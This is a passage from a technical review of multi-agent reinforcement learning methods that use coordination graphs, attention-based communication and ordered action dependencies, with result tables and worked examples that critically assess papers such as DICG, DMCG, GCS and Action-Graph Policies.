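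Li and colleagues conclude that DICG solves relative overgeneralisation, but the result may be specific to this task. A capture requires two predators in the squares next to the prey, and predators can see one another at close range. A predator can therefore wait until a partner is near, which makes a joint catch more likely and may be enough to avoid the failure.

The other tests were on SMAC and a traffic simulation, in which cars with fixed routes must cross junctions without colliding. Each car sees only one square around itself, and there can be up to 5, 10 or 20 cars at the three levels of difficulty. These are the win or success rates over five seeds, in per cent:

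| Task | All observations joined | Own observation only | DICG in the critic only | DICG in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *8m_vs_9m* | 42 ± 6 | 65 ± 16 | 87 ± 6 | 72 ± 11 |
| *3s_vs_5z* | 0 | 94 ± 5 | 99 ± 1 | 96 ± 3 |
| *6h_vs_8z* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 ± 9 |
| Traffic, easy | 97.7 ± 0.9 | 90.2 ± 6.5 | 95.6 ± 1.5 | 98.1 ± 1.9 |
| Traffic, medium | 0 | 81.3 ± 4.8 | 90.8 ± 2.9 | 80.5 ± 6.8 |
| Traffic, hard | 0 | 69.4 ± 4.9 | 82.2 ± 6.0 | 22.8 ± 4.6 |

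Li and colleagues quote earlier results for DCG of 55 ± 10 per cent on *8m_vs_9m*, 85 ± 3 on *3s_vs_5z* and 10 ± 5 on *6h_vs_8z*. On *8m_vs_9m*, critic-only DICG is 32 points ahead of DCG. The decentralised baseline, which has no graph, is also 10 points ahead of DCG, so about a third of DICG's lead over DCG probably comes from the different training algorithm.

### Why communicating at test time can do worse

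The communicating version did worse than the critic-only version on four of the six tasks. The two versions also have different critics, so this result does not show that communication hurts. According to the appendix, the critic-only version has a graph in its critic, while every other method uses a plain network there.

Compared with the decentralised baseline, adding the graph to the critic gained 22 points on *8m_vs_9m* and 13 on hard traffic. Adding communication instead, with a plain critic, gained 2 to 9 points on the three StarCraft maps and easy traffic, made almost no difference on medium traffic, and lost 47 points on hard traffic. Li and colleagues did not test a version that used the graph for both the critic and communication, which might have done best on some tasks.

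The loss on hard traffic is probably a failure of learning, because the communicating policy can represent roughly what the baseline can: it could set its graph convolution weights to zero and act on its own observation. But during training, each car's action depends on the observations of up to 19 others, most of them irrelevant to it, and the encoder and attention weights that process those observations keep changing. Li and colleagues likewise attribute the failures of centralised execution to the growing number of agents and observations. In the critic-only version, a badly trained graph makes the updates noisier but does not change the policies' inputs.

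Network size may also have contributed. In the traffic task, the communicating version's policy network had layers of 128, 64 and 32 units, half as wide as those in the critic-only version and the decentralised baseline.

### Is the learned graph better than a plain average?

To test this, Li and colleagues replaced the attention weights in the critic-only version with 1/n for every agent, so all agents received the same team average. On hard traffic, the success rate fell from 82.2 to 72.0 ± 1.3 per cent. Replacing the graph convolution with an ordinary network that received all the embeddings and attention weights gave 70.3 ± 3.8 per cent. Both results are close to the decentralised baseline's 69.4 per cent.

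The version with equal weights lost ten of the thirteen points that DICG had gained, though Li and colleagues call it "slightly" worse. Most of the benefit on this task therefore came from learning whom to attend to. However, this is only one task, and the graph was used only in the critic. The result shows that learned weights made training more effective, but not whether they help agents that communicate when they act.

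Later evidence on that question is mixed. Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *SACHI*, compared DICG with DGN, a graph network that they describe as giving all neighbours equal weight. They also tested their own method, SACHI, which reweights the graph much as DICG does and then applies two further layers of attention. These are the final rewards on five small tasks, with standard errors over five seeds:

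| Task | DGN (equal weights) | DICG | SACHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: two agents each know only the other's target | −42.0 ± 4.1 | −35.0 ± 0.1 | −25.4 ± 0.4 |
| Crypto: send a message that an opponent cannot read | 48.0 ± 0.0 | 13.4 ± 8.7 | 48.0 ± 0.0 |
| Speaker Listener: one agent sees the target, the other moves | −17.8 ± 0.7 | −22.5 ± 1.6 | −17.2 ± 0.7 |
| Adversary: reach a target without revealing it | 83.5 ± 0.3 | 36.5 ± 0.7 | 85.0 ± 2.4 |
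| Disperse: one agent in each zone | −0.39 ± 0.01 | −0.36 ± 0.01 | −0.37 ± 0.01 |

DGN, which uses equal weights, did much better than DICG on three tasks. The weights may not be the cause, since DGN has about five times as many parameters as SACHI. But SACHI clearly beat DGN only on Reference, so learned attention seems unnecessary on most of these tasks. The paper incorrectly attributes DICG's weakness to attention that depends only on the sender, when the score sᵢⱼ uses the embeddings of both agents.

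A graph can also come from outside the learning process. Gupta, Kannan and Prasanna (2026), in *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?*, gave a small language model a description of what each agent observed and asked it which agents should coordinate. The resulting weights stayed fixed for an episode. Over five seeds, this method scored higher than DICG on all four tasks. On Adversary, it scored 62.9 ± 8.6, compared with 34.3 ± 1.1 for DICG.

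This is weak evidence that the language model chose good graphs. Two of the four tasks have only two agents, and so only one pair to weight. The experiments also lack a comparison with equal weights in the same network, and DGN's 83.5 on Adversary suggests that equal weights might have done just as well.

Li and colleagues also examined the attention weights that DICG learned. In predator–prey, the weights on distant agents increased with the penalty for lone captures. They interpret this as agents looking for partners further away, which is plausible because a predator with no partner nearby must find one before it can hunt safely. But this is a correlation, and they did not test whether removing those weights would change the predators' behaviour.

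Li and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict one agent's action from another agent's embedding, and it was more accurate with the mixed embeddings than with the original ones. They suggest that agents learn one another's intentions, but a mixed embedding contains part of what the other agent observed, which alone would make that agent's action easier to predict.

### Adding groups

DICG's weights compare agents two at a time. Duan, Lu and Xuan (2024), in *Group-Aware Coordination Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add information about groups. Their method, GACG, sorts agents into groups by what they have observed over the last few steps, and then samples the edge weights from a Gaussian distribution:

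edges ~ N(μ, Σ)

The averages μ come from attention, as in DICG. The covariance Σ is meant to make edges within the same group positively correlated. The agents exchange information over the sampled graph, and a QMIX network combines their individual values, so this method has no payoffs either.

The printed formula for Σ adds the same random number to the mean weight of each edge inside a group, even if the edges belong to different groups. Edges between groups get no randomness. With groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, for example, the weights of edges 1–2 and 3–4 always shift by the same amount.

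GACG also has a training term that is meant to make agents act more like members of their own group and less like members of other groups. As printed, the term is the average difference between groups divided by the average difference within them, and training minimises it. Minimising this ratio would have the opposite effect, so either the printed formula is inverted or the code differs from it.

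On six SMAC maps with five seeds, GACG generally learned faster or won more often than QMIX, DCG, DICG and CASEC, though all methods did about equally well on two maps. Duan and colleagues varied the number of groups on two maps, and on both, two groups worked better than none, four or eight. Sampling edges with the group covariance worked better than using attention alone or sampling each edge independently. On a map with ten agents, a million steps took 7.8 hours with GACG, 6.8 with QMIX and 11.6 with DCG.

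In Duan and colleagues' tests, DICG did worst of all the methods on *8m_vs_9m*, the map where Li and colleagues had reported its largest lead over DCG. These tests used the version that passes information between agents, whereas the earlier 87 per cent win rate came from the critic-only version. But the communicating version had also beaten QMIX in 2021, by 72 to 60 per cent, so DICG's results seem to depend heavily on the implementation.

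### Adding the past

The attention weights in DICG depend only on the current embeddings. The latent temporal method of Duan and colleagues instead uses past observations to calculate a probability for each pair of agents, and samples a sparse graph from these. Gupta, Twardecka and colleagues (2025), in *TIGER-MARL*, put the past into the graph itself. In their method, TIGER, each agent has links to:

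- its most relevant current neighbours, chosen by attention;
- its own past states;
- the past states of those neighbours.

A second attention step weights all these links, accounting for how long ago each state occurred. By default, TIGER keeps half of the current edges and looks back one step. Without such limits, the graph would become very large. Gupta and colleagues count about 772,000 links to neighbours' past states alone for 13 agents and 100 steps.

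Over five trials, QMIX and DICG each learned faster and performed better at the end of training with TIGER than without it, both on Gather and on Tag, where agents chase faster opponents. The final gain over DICG on Gather was modest.

The evidence that past states matter is stronger on Gather than on Tag. On Gather, removing the links to neighbours' past states clearly hurt both versions, while removing an agent's links to its own past hurt only the QMIX version. On Tag, removing either kind of link made little difference, and looking back one step was slightly worse than not looking back. Longer histories helped, but returns stayed between about 3,600 and 3,800 for the QMIX version and between 3,900 and 4,200 for the DICG version. The agents also have recurrent networks, which already give them some memory of their own past.

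In both *TIGER-MARL* and *SACHI*, an agent's action depends on an embedding that contains other agents' observations, so real agents would have to send each other this information. *TIGER-MARL* nevertheless describes its agents as acting in a decentralised way at test time, and *SACHI* makes a similar claim for its method. Neither paper tests what happens if a link fails, which is the problem that hybrid execution methods address.

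### Bringing payoffs back

Gupta and colleagues combine mixing information with valuing joint actions in deep meta coordination graphs (DMCG). Graph convolutions mix the agents' observations, and the results become the inputs to DCG's utilities and payoffs. The agents then run max-plus over all pairs, as in DCG. A pair's payoff can depend on something that only a third agent has seen, which it cannot in DCG. For any given observations, though, the value is still a sum over pairs, so DMCG cannot represent the parity reward.

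DMCG builds its graphs from K base graphs A₁, …, A_K, which are meant to stand for different kinds of relationship between agents. In each of L layers it takes a weighted mixture of them, and then it multiplies the mixtures together:

A⁽ˡ⁾ = Σₖ αₖ⁽ˡ⁾ Aₖ

A_meta = A⁽¹⁾ A⁽²⁾ … A⁽ᴸ⁾

Multiplying two graphs connects agents that are two steps apart, so the product can capture indirect influence. Several such products run in parallel with different weights.

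The problem with this description is that all the base graphs start as complete graphs, and nothing in the formulas changes them. A mixture of identical complete graphs is also complete, and multiplying such graphs still gives every pair of different agents the same weight. The learned weights αₖ would then have no effect on who listens to whom. These weights also don't depend on the observations, so the graph would be the same in every situation, unlike DICG's. Yet Gupta and colleagues found that using only one base graph made results worse on Gather, which suggests that their code does something the formulas leave out.

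DMCG still did well on four MACO tasks with four seeds each. The comparison used the communicating version of DICG with a QMIX network in place of actor–critic training:

| Method | Payoffs? | Gather (wins) | Disperse (return) | Pursuit (prey caught) | Hallway (wins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMCG | Yes | 98% | −1.4 | 4.6 | 99% |
| DCG | Yes | 78% | −2.0 | 4.4 | 98% |
| Non-linear graph | Yes | 99% | −2.2 | 3.0 | 65% |
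| DICG | No | 97% | −0.4 | 0.0 | 82% |
| GACG | No | 83% | −1.0 | 0.0 | 2% |

The Pursuit results are the best evidence of what DICG loses by not using explicit payoffs, because the task penalises lone attempts to catch prey. Every method with payoffs, including CASEC, learned to catch prey, while DICG and GACG caught none. This is consistent with the calculation for the hunters, and it limits the earlier claim that DICG solves relative overgeneralisation. The change from actor–critic training to QMIX, which cannot represent the hunters' rewards, may also have contributed to DICG's failure.

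On Disperse the order is reversed, and the two methods without payoffs outperform the other three. Agents need to know which hospital needs staff and how many others will go, so information about the whole team may matter more than the value of any pair of actions. Gather also depends on information that only some agents have, and mixing observations raised the win rate from DCG's 78 per cent to 98 per cent.

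In their short AAMAS 2026 version, Gupta and colleagues attribute these gains to how DMCG composes its graphs, not to its size. On Gather, they made the networks in DCG and DICG about as large as DMCG's, and both still did worse. This rules out size as the whole explanation, but a version of DMCG that simply averaged the team's observations would better test the composed graphs.

The extra layers are slow to train. On Gather, DMCG needed 180,000 episodes and nine hours to reach its best result, while DICG needed 800,000 episodes but only two and a half hours. On a scenario from SMACv2, a less predictable successor to SMAC, DMCG did about as well as DCG, and QMIX beat both.

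## Action dependency graphs: agents that decide in order

Graph convolutions can give an agent information about what its teammates have observed, but not about what they are about to do. Agents can share their actions too if they choose one after another within a time step and each sees some of the actions already chosen. A later agent can then fit its action to the earlier ones without searching over joint actions.

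### What seeing earlier actions adds

By the chain rule of probability, any joint policy is a product with one factor per agent:

π(a₁, …, aₙ | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × π₂(a₂ | s, a₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Researchers call such policies action-dependent, and auto-regressive if every agent sees all the earlier actions, as in this formula. Independent policies leave the earlier actions out of every factor, so they cannot represent most joint distributions. If the two hunters choose in order, the first can toss a coin to pick left or right and the second can follow. They then go left together on some hunts and right together on others but never split up, which independent hunters could not achieve.

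A team whose agents all see the full state can act optimally without action dependencies. *Context-Aware Bayesian Network Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) points out that such a team always has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic, and that independent agents can carry out any deterministic policy. But gradient ascent on independent policies can miss the optimal policy and stop at a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own part.

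*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem* (Wen, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), an auto-regressive method built on the type of neural network behind language models. An encoder reads all agents' observations, and a decoder produces their actions one at a time, much as a language model produces words. Wen and colleagues report better results than MAPPO on StarCraft, robot control and football tasks. The gain may not come from sharing actions, because the encoder also shares every agent's observations.

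MAT relies on an identity about advantages. An agent's advantage is how much its action raises the expected return, given the actions of the agents before it and averaged over those of the agents after it. These always add up to the advantage of the joint action:

A(a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(a₁) + A₂(a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(a₁, …, aₙ)

If each agent in turn picks an action with a positive advantage, the joint action is better than the current average. Eight agents with six actions each then compare 48 actions instead of every joint action.

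Wen and colleagues add that maximising each agent's own advantage is equivalent to maximising the joint advantage. This is not true of a single update, as the two hunters show. With a prize of 10, a penalty of 5 and each hunter catching one time in six, the advantages are as follows:

| Joint action | First hunter | Second hunter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both catch | −1.39 | 12.50 | 11.11 |
| Only the first catches | −1.39 | −2.50 | −3.89 |
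| Only the second catches | 0.28 | −4.17 | −3.89 |
| Neither catches | 0.28 | 0.83 | 1.11 |

The first hunter does better by waiting, and the second hunter's best reply is then to wait too. But over repeated updates, the second hunter can learn to catch after a catch and wait after a wait. Catching then earns the first hunter 10 and waiting earns it 0, so relative overgeneralisation disappears. For this to happen, the second hunter must learn its reply to a catch before the first hunter stops catching.

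Full ordering scales poorly with team size. It needs n(n − 1)/2 dependencies for n agents, and the last agent must learn a reply to every combination of the other agents' actions. With eight agents and six actions each, there are 6⁷ = 279,936 combinations in each state, so a table of the last agent's policy alone would be as large as the full table of joint action values. A neural network can generalise across these combinations, but it still has to learn which earlier actions matter.

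MAT can process all agents at once in training because their actions are already recorded. But when the team acts, MAT needs one decoding step per agent. *SrSv* (2025) notes that MAT's code computes action probabilities for every agent at each step and uses only one agent's. With ten agents, it computes 100 sets of probabilities to choose ten actions.

### When a few dependencies are enough

Ding, Tang and Jing, in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, studied which dependencies a team can leave out. An action dependency graph has no cycles, because agents that waited for one another would never act. If N(i) is the set of agents with an arrow to i, whose actions i sees before it chooses, the joint policy is

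π(a | s) = Πᵢ πᵢ(aᵢ | s, the actions of N(i))

With no arrows, the policies are independent. With an arrow from every agent to every later one, the formula becomes the full chain rule.

A policy is locally optimal relative to the graph if no agent can raise the expected value by changing its reply, in any state and for any actions it might see. The other agents keep their current policies, so later ones may react to the change. Because an agent must reply well even to actions that earlier agents never take, the condition is stronger than a Nash equilibrium, except on a graph without arrows, where the two are the same.

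The main theorem applies when the joint action value is a sum of payoffs along a known coordination graph. Number the agents in the order in which they decide, and let

N(i) = all agents before i that neighbour any of the agents i, i + 1, …, n in the coordination graph

If each agent sees the action of every earlier agent that neighbours it or any agent that decides after it, then every locally optimal policy is globally optimal.

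The proof works backwards from agent n. This agent sees all its neighbours in the coordination graph, so its reply is the best one whatever the rest of the team does. Agent n − 1 sees every earlier agent that shares a payoff with either of the last two, so its locally optimal choice maximises all the payoffs that these two agents can still influence. The same reasoning applies to each earlier agent, and once it reaches agent 1, it shows that the team's joint action has the highest possible value. This holds in every state, so the policy satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, the standard condition for acting optimally over many steps.

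Variable elimination processes the agents in the reverse of the order in which they act. In the four-agent example of Guestrin and colleagues, it eliminates agent 4 first. Under the theorem, agent 4 would act last, after seeing the actions of agents 2 and 3, and its policy would consist of the same best replies to them. But variable elimination requires known payoffs and repeats the calculation in every state, while a trained policy already contains the replies.

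The theorem's condition is sufficient for global optimality but not necessary, and it can require more arrows than variable elimination would. Suppose four agents form a line A–B–C–D and decide in the order B, C, A, D. The condition requires A to see C, because C neighbours D, which decides later. But A shares a payoff only with B, so it gains nothing by seeing C.

Pairwise rewards do not guarantee that the value function is a sum of pairwise terms along the graph, as the example of three agents preparing for a project showed. Ding and colleagues prove that the value function has this form if the rewards and the transition probabilities are both sums of pairwise terms. The transition probabilities are such a sum if, for example, one pair of neighbours is chosen at random at each step and only their actions affect the next state.

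### Three agents on a line

A one-shot game on the line 1–2–3 shows what the arrows do. Each pair of neighbours earns 1 if both choose action 0, 0.6 if both choose action 1, and 0 if they differ. The team therefore earns 2 if all three agents choose action 0, and 1.2 if all choose action 1.

Independent agents can get stuck when all choose 1. If agent 1 or agent 3 switches alone, the total falls to 0.6, and if agent 2 switches alone, it falls to 0.

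With the arrows 1→2 and 2→3 added, agent 3 does best by copying agent 2. If agent 1 has chosen 0, agent 2 can expect a total of 2 from choosing 0 and 0.6 from choosing 1. If agent 1 has chosen 1, the totals are 1 and 1.2. Agent 2 therefore copies agent 1, so agent 1 can expect 2 from choosing 0 and 1.2 from choosing 1. It chooses 0, and the others do the same.

The arrows 1→2 and 3→2 do not have this effect, although there are just as many. Agent 2 sees both its neighbours, and its best reply is to choose 1 only if both did. If all three agents choose 1 and agent 1 switches to 0, agent 2 follows, but agent 3 stays at 1 and the total payoff falls to 1. Agents 1 and 3 would have to switch together. The theorem also requires the arrow 1→3 because these two agents, though they have no payoff with each other, both neighbour agent 2, which decides after them.

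### How the order affects the cost

The number of arrows depends on the order in which the agents decide. In a star, every outer agent neighbours only the centre. If the centre decides first, each outer agent needs to see only the centre's action, which takes n − 1 arrows. If the centre decides last, it must see every outer agent's action, and each outer agent must see the actions of the outer agents before it, since they all neighbour the centre. This takes n(n − 1)/2 arrows, as many as full ordering.

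The next table applies the condition to several graphs. Agents that do not wait for one another can choose in the same turn.

| Coordination graph | Order | Arrows | Arrows for 10 agents | Turns for 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | From one end to the other | n − 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Ring | Around the ring | 2n − 3 | 17 | 10 |
| Star | Centre first | n − 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Star | Centre last | n(n − 1)/2 | 45 | 10 |
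| Complete graph | Any | n(n − 1)/2 | 45 | 10 |

Finding the best order is as hard as finding the best elimination order, which is NP-complete. Ding and colleagues use a greedy rule that fills the last place first and works backwards. At each step it picks the agent that leaves the later agents with the fewest neighbours among the earlier ones. This keeps the number of arrows low but is not designed to reduce the number of turns. For example, a line and a star of ten agents can each have only nine arrows, but the line takes five times as many turns.

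### Tests on payoff games, traffic and StarCraft

Ding and colleagues first tested one-shot games with pairwise payoffs on a star, a ring, a tree and a mesh. Each agent had five actions, and the payoffs created several Nash equilibria. In the five-agent ring, for example, the team earns 5 if everyone chooses action 0, and no agent gains by switching alone, but the best joint action earns 14.1. Agents using sparse graphs that met the theorem's condition reached the optimum. Agents using full ordering did too, but each learning step took longer. Independent policies often stopped at a worse equilibrium.

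The gains were smaller in a traffic simulation with one signal at each junction of a 3 × 3 grid. Each signal observed only its own junction, and the shared reward penalized the difference between the numbers of vehicles entering and leaving. Ding and colleagues gave QMIX and MAPPO agents the actions already chosen by other signals as extra inputs. Over ten seeds, agents using either sparse or full ordering learned faster than independent policies but performed only marginally better by the end of training. Ding and colleagues suggest that signals that observe only their own junctions cannot make full use of one another's actions. The sparse graph had 20 arrows, compared with 36 in the full graph, but one chain of arrows ran through all nine junctions, so the signals still had to choose one at a time.

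On the StarCraft map *MMM2*, also with ten seeds, QMIX with a sparse dependency graph beat ordinary QMIX, while QMIX with full ordering did worse. Ding and colleagues suggest that full ordering needs more data, which is plausible because the last of the ten units has nine actions to consider. However, they built the coordination graph by hand, placing nine units in a grid and linking the tenth to three of them. There is no evidence that the values in the battle follow this graph, and the paper does not compare it with other graphs of the same size. The result favours fewer dependencies but does not test the theorem.

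The QMIX version also departs from the theory in how it picks actions. Each agent's utility depends on the actions it sees, and the agents take turns choosing the action that maximises their own utility. The paper treats this as maximising the team's value, but an early choice also changes the utilities of later agents. In the line game, agent 1's utility could be 0 for both actions, agent 2's could be the payoff it shares with agent 1, and agent 3's could be the payoff it shares with agent 2. These utilities add up to the exact reward for every joint action, but agent 1 has no reason to prefer action 0. If it picks action 1, the others follow and the team earns 1.2.

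The theorem also assumes that every agent sees the full state and that the coordination graph is known, which limits its use in practice. The agents need working communication links at test time, though their messages are short, with one action per arrow, compared with the 64-number summaries that neighbours exchange in DCG. A bigger drawback is that agents must wait for others to choose first. Gupta and colleagues avoid this in Action-Graph Policies by having agents choose their actions simultaneously, based on a shared context.

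### Learning the dependencies

If nobody knows the coordination graph, the team can try to learn the arrows directly, but it then needs a way to prevent cycles. Ruan, Du and colleagues (2022), in *GCS*, train a network that proposes a graph from the agents' observations, and penalise cycles with the quantity

trace(e^A) − n

Here A is a matrix with a 1 for each arrow and 0 elsewhere. Its kth power counts the routes that follow k arrows. The trace of that power, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, counts the routes that return to their starting point. The exponential adds up all the powers with shrinking weights, so the penalty is zero only if there are no cycles. With two agents, a single arrow gives a penalty of 0, and arrows in both directions give about 1.09. A second penalty discourages chains of more than a chosen number of agents.

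A penalty makes cycles less likely but cannot exclude them. Chen and Zhang object that GCS therefore has to remove arrows by a fixed rule, which can harm performance and which gradients cannot pass through. Their own method builds the graph as

G = Πᵀ U Π

where Π is a permutation matrix that puts the agents in order, and U is an upper triangular matrix that selects which earlier agents each one sees. Two networks choose Π and U from the agents' observations. Every arrow points forward in the order, so a cycle is impossible. Training uses smooth approximations of these yes-or-no choices to compute gradients, and can also penalise graphs with too many arrows.

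In both methods, the network that generates the graph takes every agent's observations as input. So even if the graph is sparse, the team must collect all the observations in one place before each action.

Ruan and colleagues tested chains of different lengths in a game where ten agents each choose a number and the team's reward depends on a weighted total. The reward peaks when the total is close to 5 or to −5, so the agents have to settle on one of the two. Longer chains helped at first, but the gains levelled off and results got worse at depths of eight and nine. They judged a depth of five the best compromise, and suspect that deeper graphs make a good policy harder to learn.

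They also compared the learned graphs, which had about 28 arrows on average, with one fixed graph of the same size and depth. These are the mean rewards when they removed arrows from the trained teams:

| Arrows removed | 0 | 3 | 7 | 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed graph | 45.3 | 40.7 | 30.8 | 25.8 | 26.2 |
| Learned graph | 41.6 | 40.9 | 37.9 | 30.5 | 26.1 |

On this task, the team with the fixed graph earned more reward than the team with the learned graph when every arrow was in place, but the learned graph made its team less sensitive to losing a few arrows. Both teams lost more than a third of their reward when all the arrows were removed, though agents trained independently from the start might have earned more than either team did without arrows.

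GCS earned more reward than VDN, QMIX, DCG and DGN in three football scenarios, over ten seeds. On a navigation task where agents spread out over landmarks, it did about as well as DGN, in which agents share observations but not actions. Ordering still has an intuitive use in this task. In one episode, agent 3 headed for the bottom-left landmark, agent 4 then took the bottom-right one, and the other two agents chose from the remaining landmarks.

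Chen and Zhang also analyze fixed graphs theoretically, for small problems with exact gradients and assuming that the policies converge. Under these assumptions, any dependency graph leads to a Nash equilibrium, and full ordering leads to a global optimum if the team continues to visit every combination of state and earlier actions. That last condition failed in their experiment because some combinations became vanishingly rare during training. The second hunter has the same problem if the first stops catching too soon. Over 50 seeds, full ordering beat independent policies but fell short of the optimum. A line of dependencies did about as well as full ordering with five agents, but poorly with three.

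Their learned graphs performed about as well as full ordering on a five-agent version of this game and on Aloha with ten islands, and both beat independent policies. In one step of Aloha, island 7 sent its message because it saw that two nearby islands would stay silent. Under independent policies, it stayed silent to avoid a possible collision. But the islands also shared observations along the arrows, so part of the gain on Aloha may come from the shared observations.

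On StarCraft, the agents shared only their actions. Without a penalty on density, the learned graph kept almost every possible arrow on *6h_vs_8z* and about 70 per cent of them on *MMM2*, and dense dependencies did much better than independent policies on both maps. This seems to conflict with the finding that full ordering made QMIX worse on *MMM2*. However, the training algorithms differ, and Chen and Zhang's agents had no memory of earlier steps, so a teammate's current action may have given them more information. Chen and Zhang also gradually removed all the arrows during training, and the resulting policies still beat those that had been independent throughout.

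Learning the order of the agents brought no benefit on these two maps, so Chen and Zhang kept it fixed. Others have continued to work on the order, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a key modelling choice for methods like MAT. *PMAT* (2025) learns to sample a good order, while *AOAD-MAT* (2025) predicts after each action which agent should go next. In both, as in MAT, each agent's action depends on all earlier actions. By the chain rule, such a policy can represent any joint policy in any order, provided that the agents share their observations. A better order can therefore make learning easier, but it does not enlarge the set of joint policies that can be represented.

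### Sharing actions instead of states

When agents see different parts of the state, an action also carries information about what its sender has observed. Liu, Jing and Wang (2026), in *Action-Dependent Policies for Multi-Agent Linear Quadratic Regulation*, calculate how far this can replace sharing the state itself. In linear-quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the actions, which are continuous, and the cost is a quadratic function of both. The best central controller sets each action to a weighted sum of all the agents' states. Liu and colleagues let each agent use only some of the states and some of the other agents' actions:

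uᵢ = −Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ xⱼ + Σⱼ Lᵢⱼ uⱼ

where xⱼ is the state of agent j, uⱼ is its action, and K and L contain the weights.

If each state has n numbers and each action has m, these policies can represent almost every linear controller for N agents exactly when every agent satisfies

m × (actions it sees) + n × (states it sees, including its own) ≥ nN

When actions and states are the same size, each agent must therefore see at least N actions and states combined, and one shared action can replace one shared state.

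If three agents each have a single number as their state and another as their action, agent 1 must see all three states because it sees no earlier actions. Agent 2 can use its own state, one other state and agent 1's action. Agent 3 needs only its own state and the first two actions. Each of those actions is a weighted sum of the three states, which gives agent 3 two equations for the two states it cannot see. This works unless the equations are redundant, for example because both actions weight the unseen states in the same proportions. Actions could not replace states in this way if each action were a choice such as catching or waiting, which reveals much less about the state.

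Even if such a policy can represent the best controller, training may not find it. In one example with two agents, agent 2 should respond to agent 1's state but can infer it only from agent 1's action. The loss approaches its lowest possible value as agent 1's action shrinks towards zero, so agent 2 has to multiply the weakening signal by an ever larger weight. Under plain gradient descent, this weight grows without limit.

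Liu and colleagues prove that a penalty on the squared weights in L restores convergence, though not necessarily to the best policy. They also propose training first without shared actions, then adding them and training until the gradient is small. The final cost is never higher than the cost after the first stage. In the two-agent example, this method reduced the cost from 0.381 to 0.242, close to the lower limit of 0.240, with a weight of about 23 on agent 1's action.

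A simulation with six agents shows how the benefit grows with the number of arrows:

| Arrows for sharing actions | Final cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 130.07 |
| 6 | 99.08 |
| 14 | 92.04, equal to the best central controller |
| 15 (full ordering) | 92.04 |

The first six arrows removed about four fifths of the avoidable cost, and the fifteenth was redundant because 14 already satisfied the condition. These results come from a single randomly generated system whose dynamics the algorithm knew. Liu and colleagues do not determine how much of the gap a given set of arrows will close in graphs that do not satisfy the condition.

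## Action-Graph Policies: a learned graph over actions

Agents that decide one after another can respond to earlier choices, but each has to wait for the agents before it. In *Action-Graph Policies* (AGP), Gupta and colleagues try to coordinate actions without this wait. Before any agent chooses, a neural network compares all the actions available to all the agents and gives each agent a summary of the result. The agents then choose at the same time.

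### From action nodes to a choice

The graph has one node for each agent–action pair, so two hunters who can each catch or wait have four nodes. A shared encoder φ turns agent i's observation and one of its actions into a vector:

x(i, a) = φ(oᵢ, a)

Every node then takes a weighted average over all the nodes in the graph:

h(i, a) = Σ₍ⱼ,b₎ α(i, a; j, b) x(j, b)

The weights α come from attention, as in DICG, but there is one for each pair of nodes instead of each pair of agents. In the experiments, AGP used two layers of attention with four separate sets of weights, or heads, in each. It then averages the vectors of an agent's available actions into a single "coordination context":

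κᵢ = the mean of h(i, a) over agent i's available actions

Finally, each agent picks the action with the highest value Qᵢ(a | oᵢ, κᵢ). Training uses Q-learning, and the errors also adjust the attention weights, so nobody has to design the graph.

The nodes stand for actions agents could take, not actions they have taken. The context therefore depends only on the agents' observations and available actions. An agent can use the context to learn something about its teammates' situations, but not their decisions, which it would see in an action dependency graph.

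With N agents and A actions each, the graph has NA nodes, and each head computes (NA)² weights per layer. For L layers, H heads and vectors of d numbers, the total cost is of order

L H N² A² d

Doubling either the number of agents or the number of actions therefore quadruples the work. The next table compares this with other methods:

| Team | Action nodes | Attention weights per head and layer | Weights with one node per agent | Payoff entries in DCG, full graph |
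|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 agents, 2 actions | 12 | 144 | 36 | 60 |
| 8 agents, 6 actions | 48 | 2,304 | 64 | 1,008 |
| 8 agents, 13 actions | 104 | 10,816 | 64 | 4,732 |
| 20 agents, 13 actions | 260 | 67,600 | 400 | 32,110 |

AGP has a little over twice as many weights as DCG has payoff entries, but it needs no search afterwards. It also requires the same amount of computation in every situation, whereas exact search on a coordination graph can take exponential time.

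The attention step needs the observations of the whole team, although Gupta and colleagues describe the agents as acting without a central controller. Either a central computer collects the observations and sends back the contexts, or every agent broadcasts its observation and repeats the whole calculation. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (2026) calls a shared component like the central computer a proxy, and describes it as a very strong constraint because every agent needs a perfect link to it whenever the team acts.

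### The case against independent policies

Gupta and colleagues argue that research on value functions has overlooked how agents act after training. Newer methods can represent more value functions than QMIX, but at test time their agents still choose their actions independently. If the right joint action requires the agents' choices to depend on one another, independent policies may be unable to produce it, however accurate the value function is. They call this the policy-side bottleneck.

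The argument is sound when the agents have different information. Böhmer and colleagues had already made a similar point about what they called "artificial decentralization", using the task in which only one agent can see whether a catch is safe. *Action-Graph Policies* goes further, arguing that independence itself is the obstacle, even when the agents have nothing to communicate.

### The Top-K game

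The main experiment is a one-shot game for six agents. Each agent receives a private signal, a random number between 0 and 1, which might represent a drone's battery level. The team gets +1 if only the two agents with the highest signals act, and −1 otherwise.

An agent that sees only its own signal has to guess whether it is among the top two. With a signal of 0.7, for example, it is among them only 53 per cent of the time. Knowing the joint reward exactly would not help, because the agent would still not know the other five signals.

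Gupta and colleagues calculate a limit for independent agents by assuming that each acts with the same probability p. The chance that exactly two act is then

15 p² (1 − p)⁴

which is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 32.9 per cent. They trained each method for three million rounds and averaged the results over five runs:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| QMIX, the lowest of the other methods | 23.2% |
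| Calculated limit for independent agents | 32.9% |
| DCG, the highest of the other methods | 45.0% |
| AGP | 95.7% |

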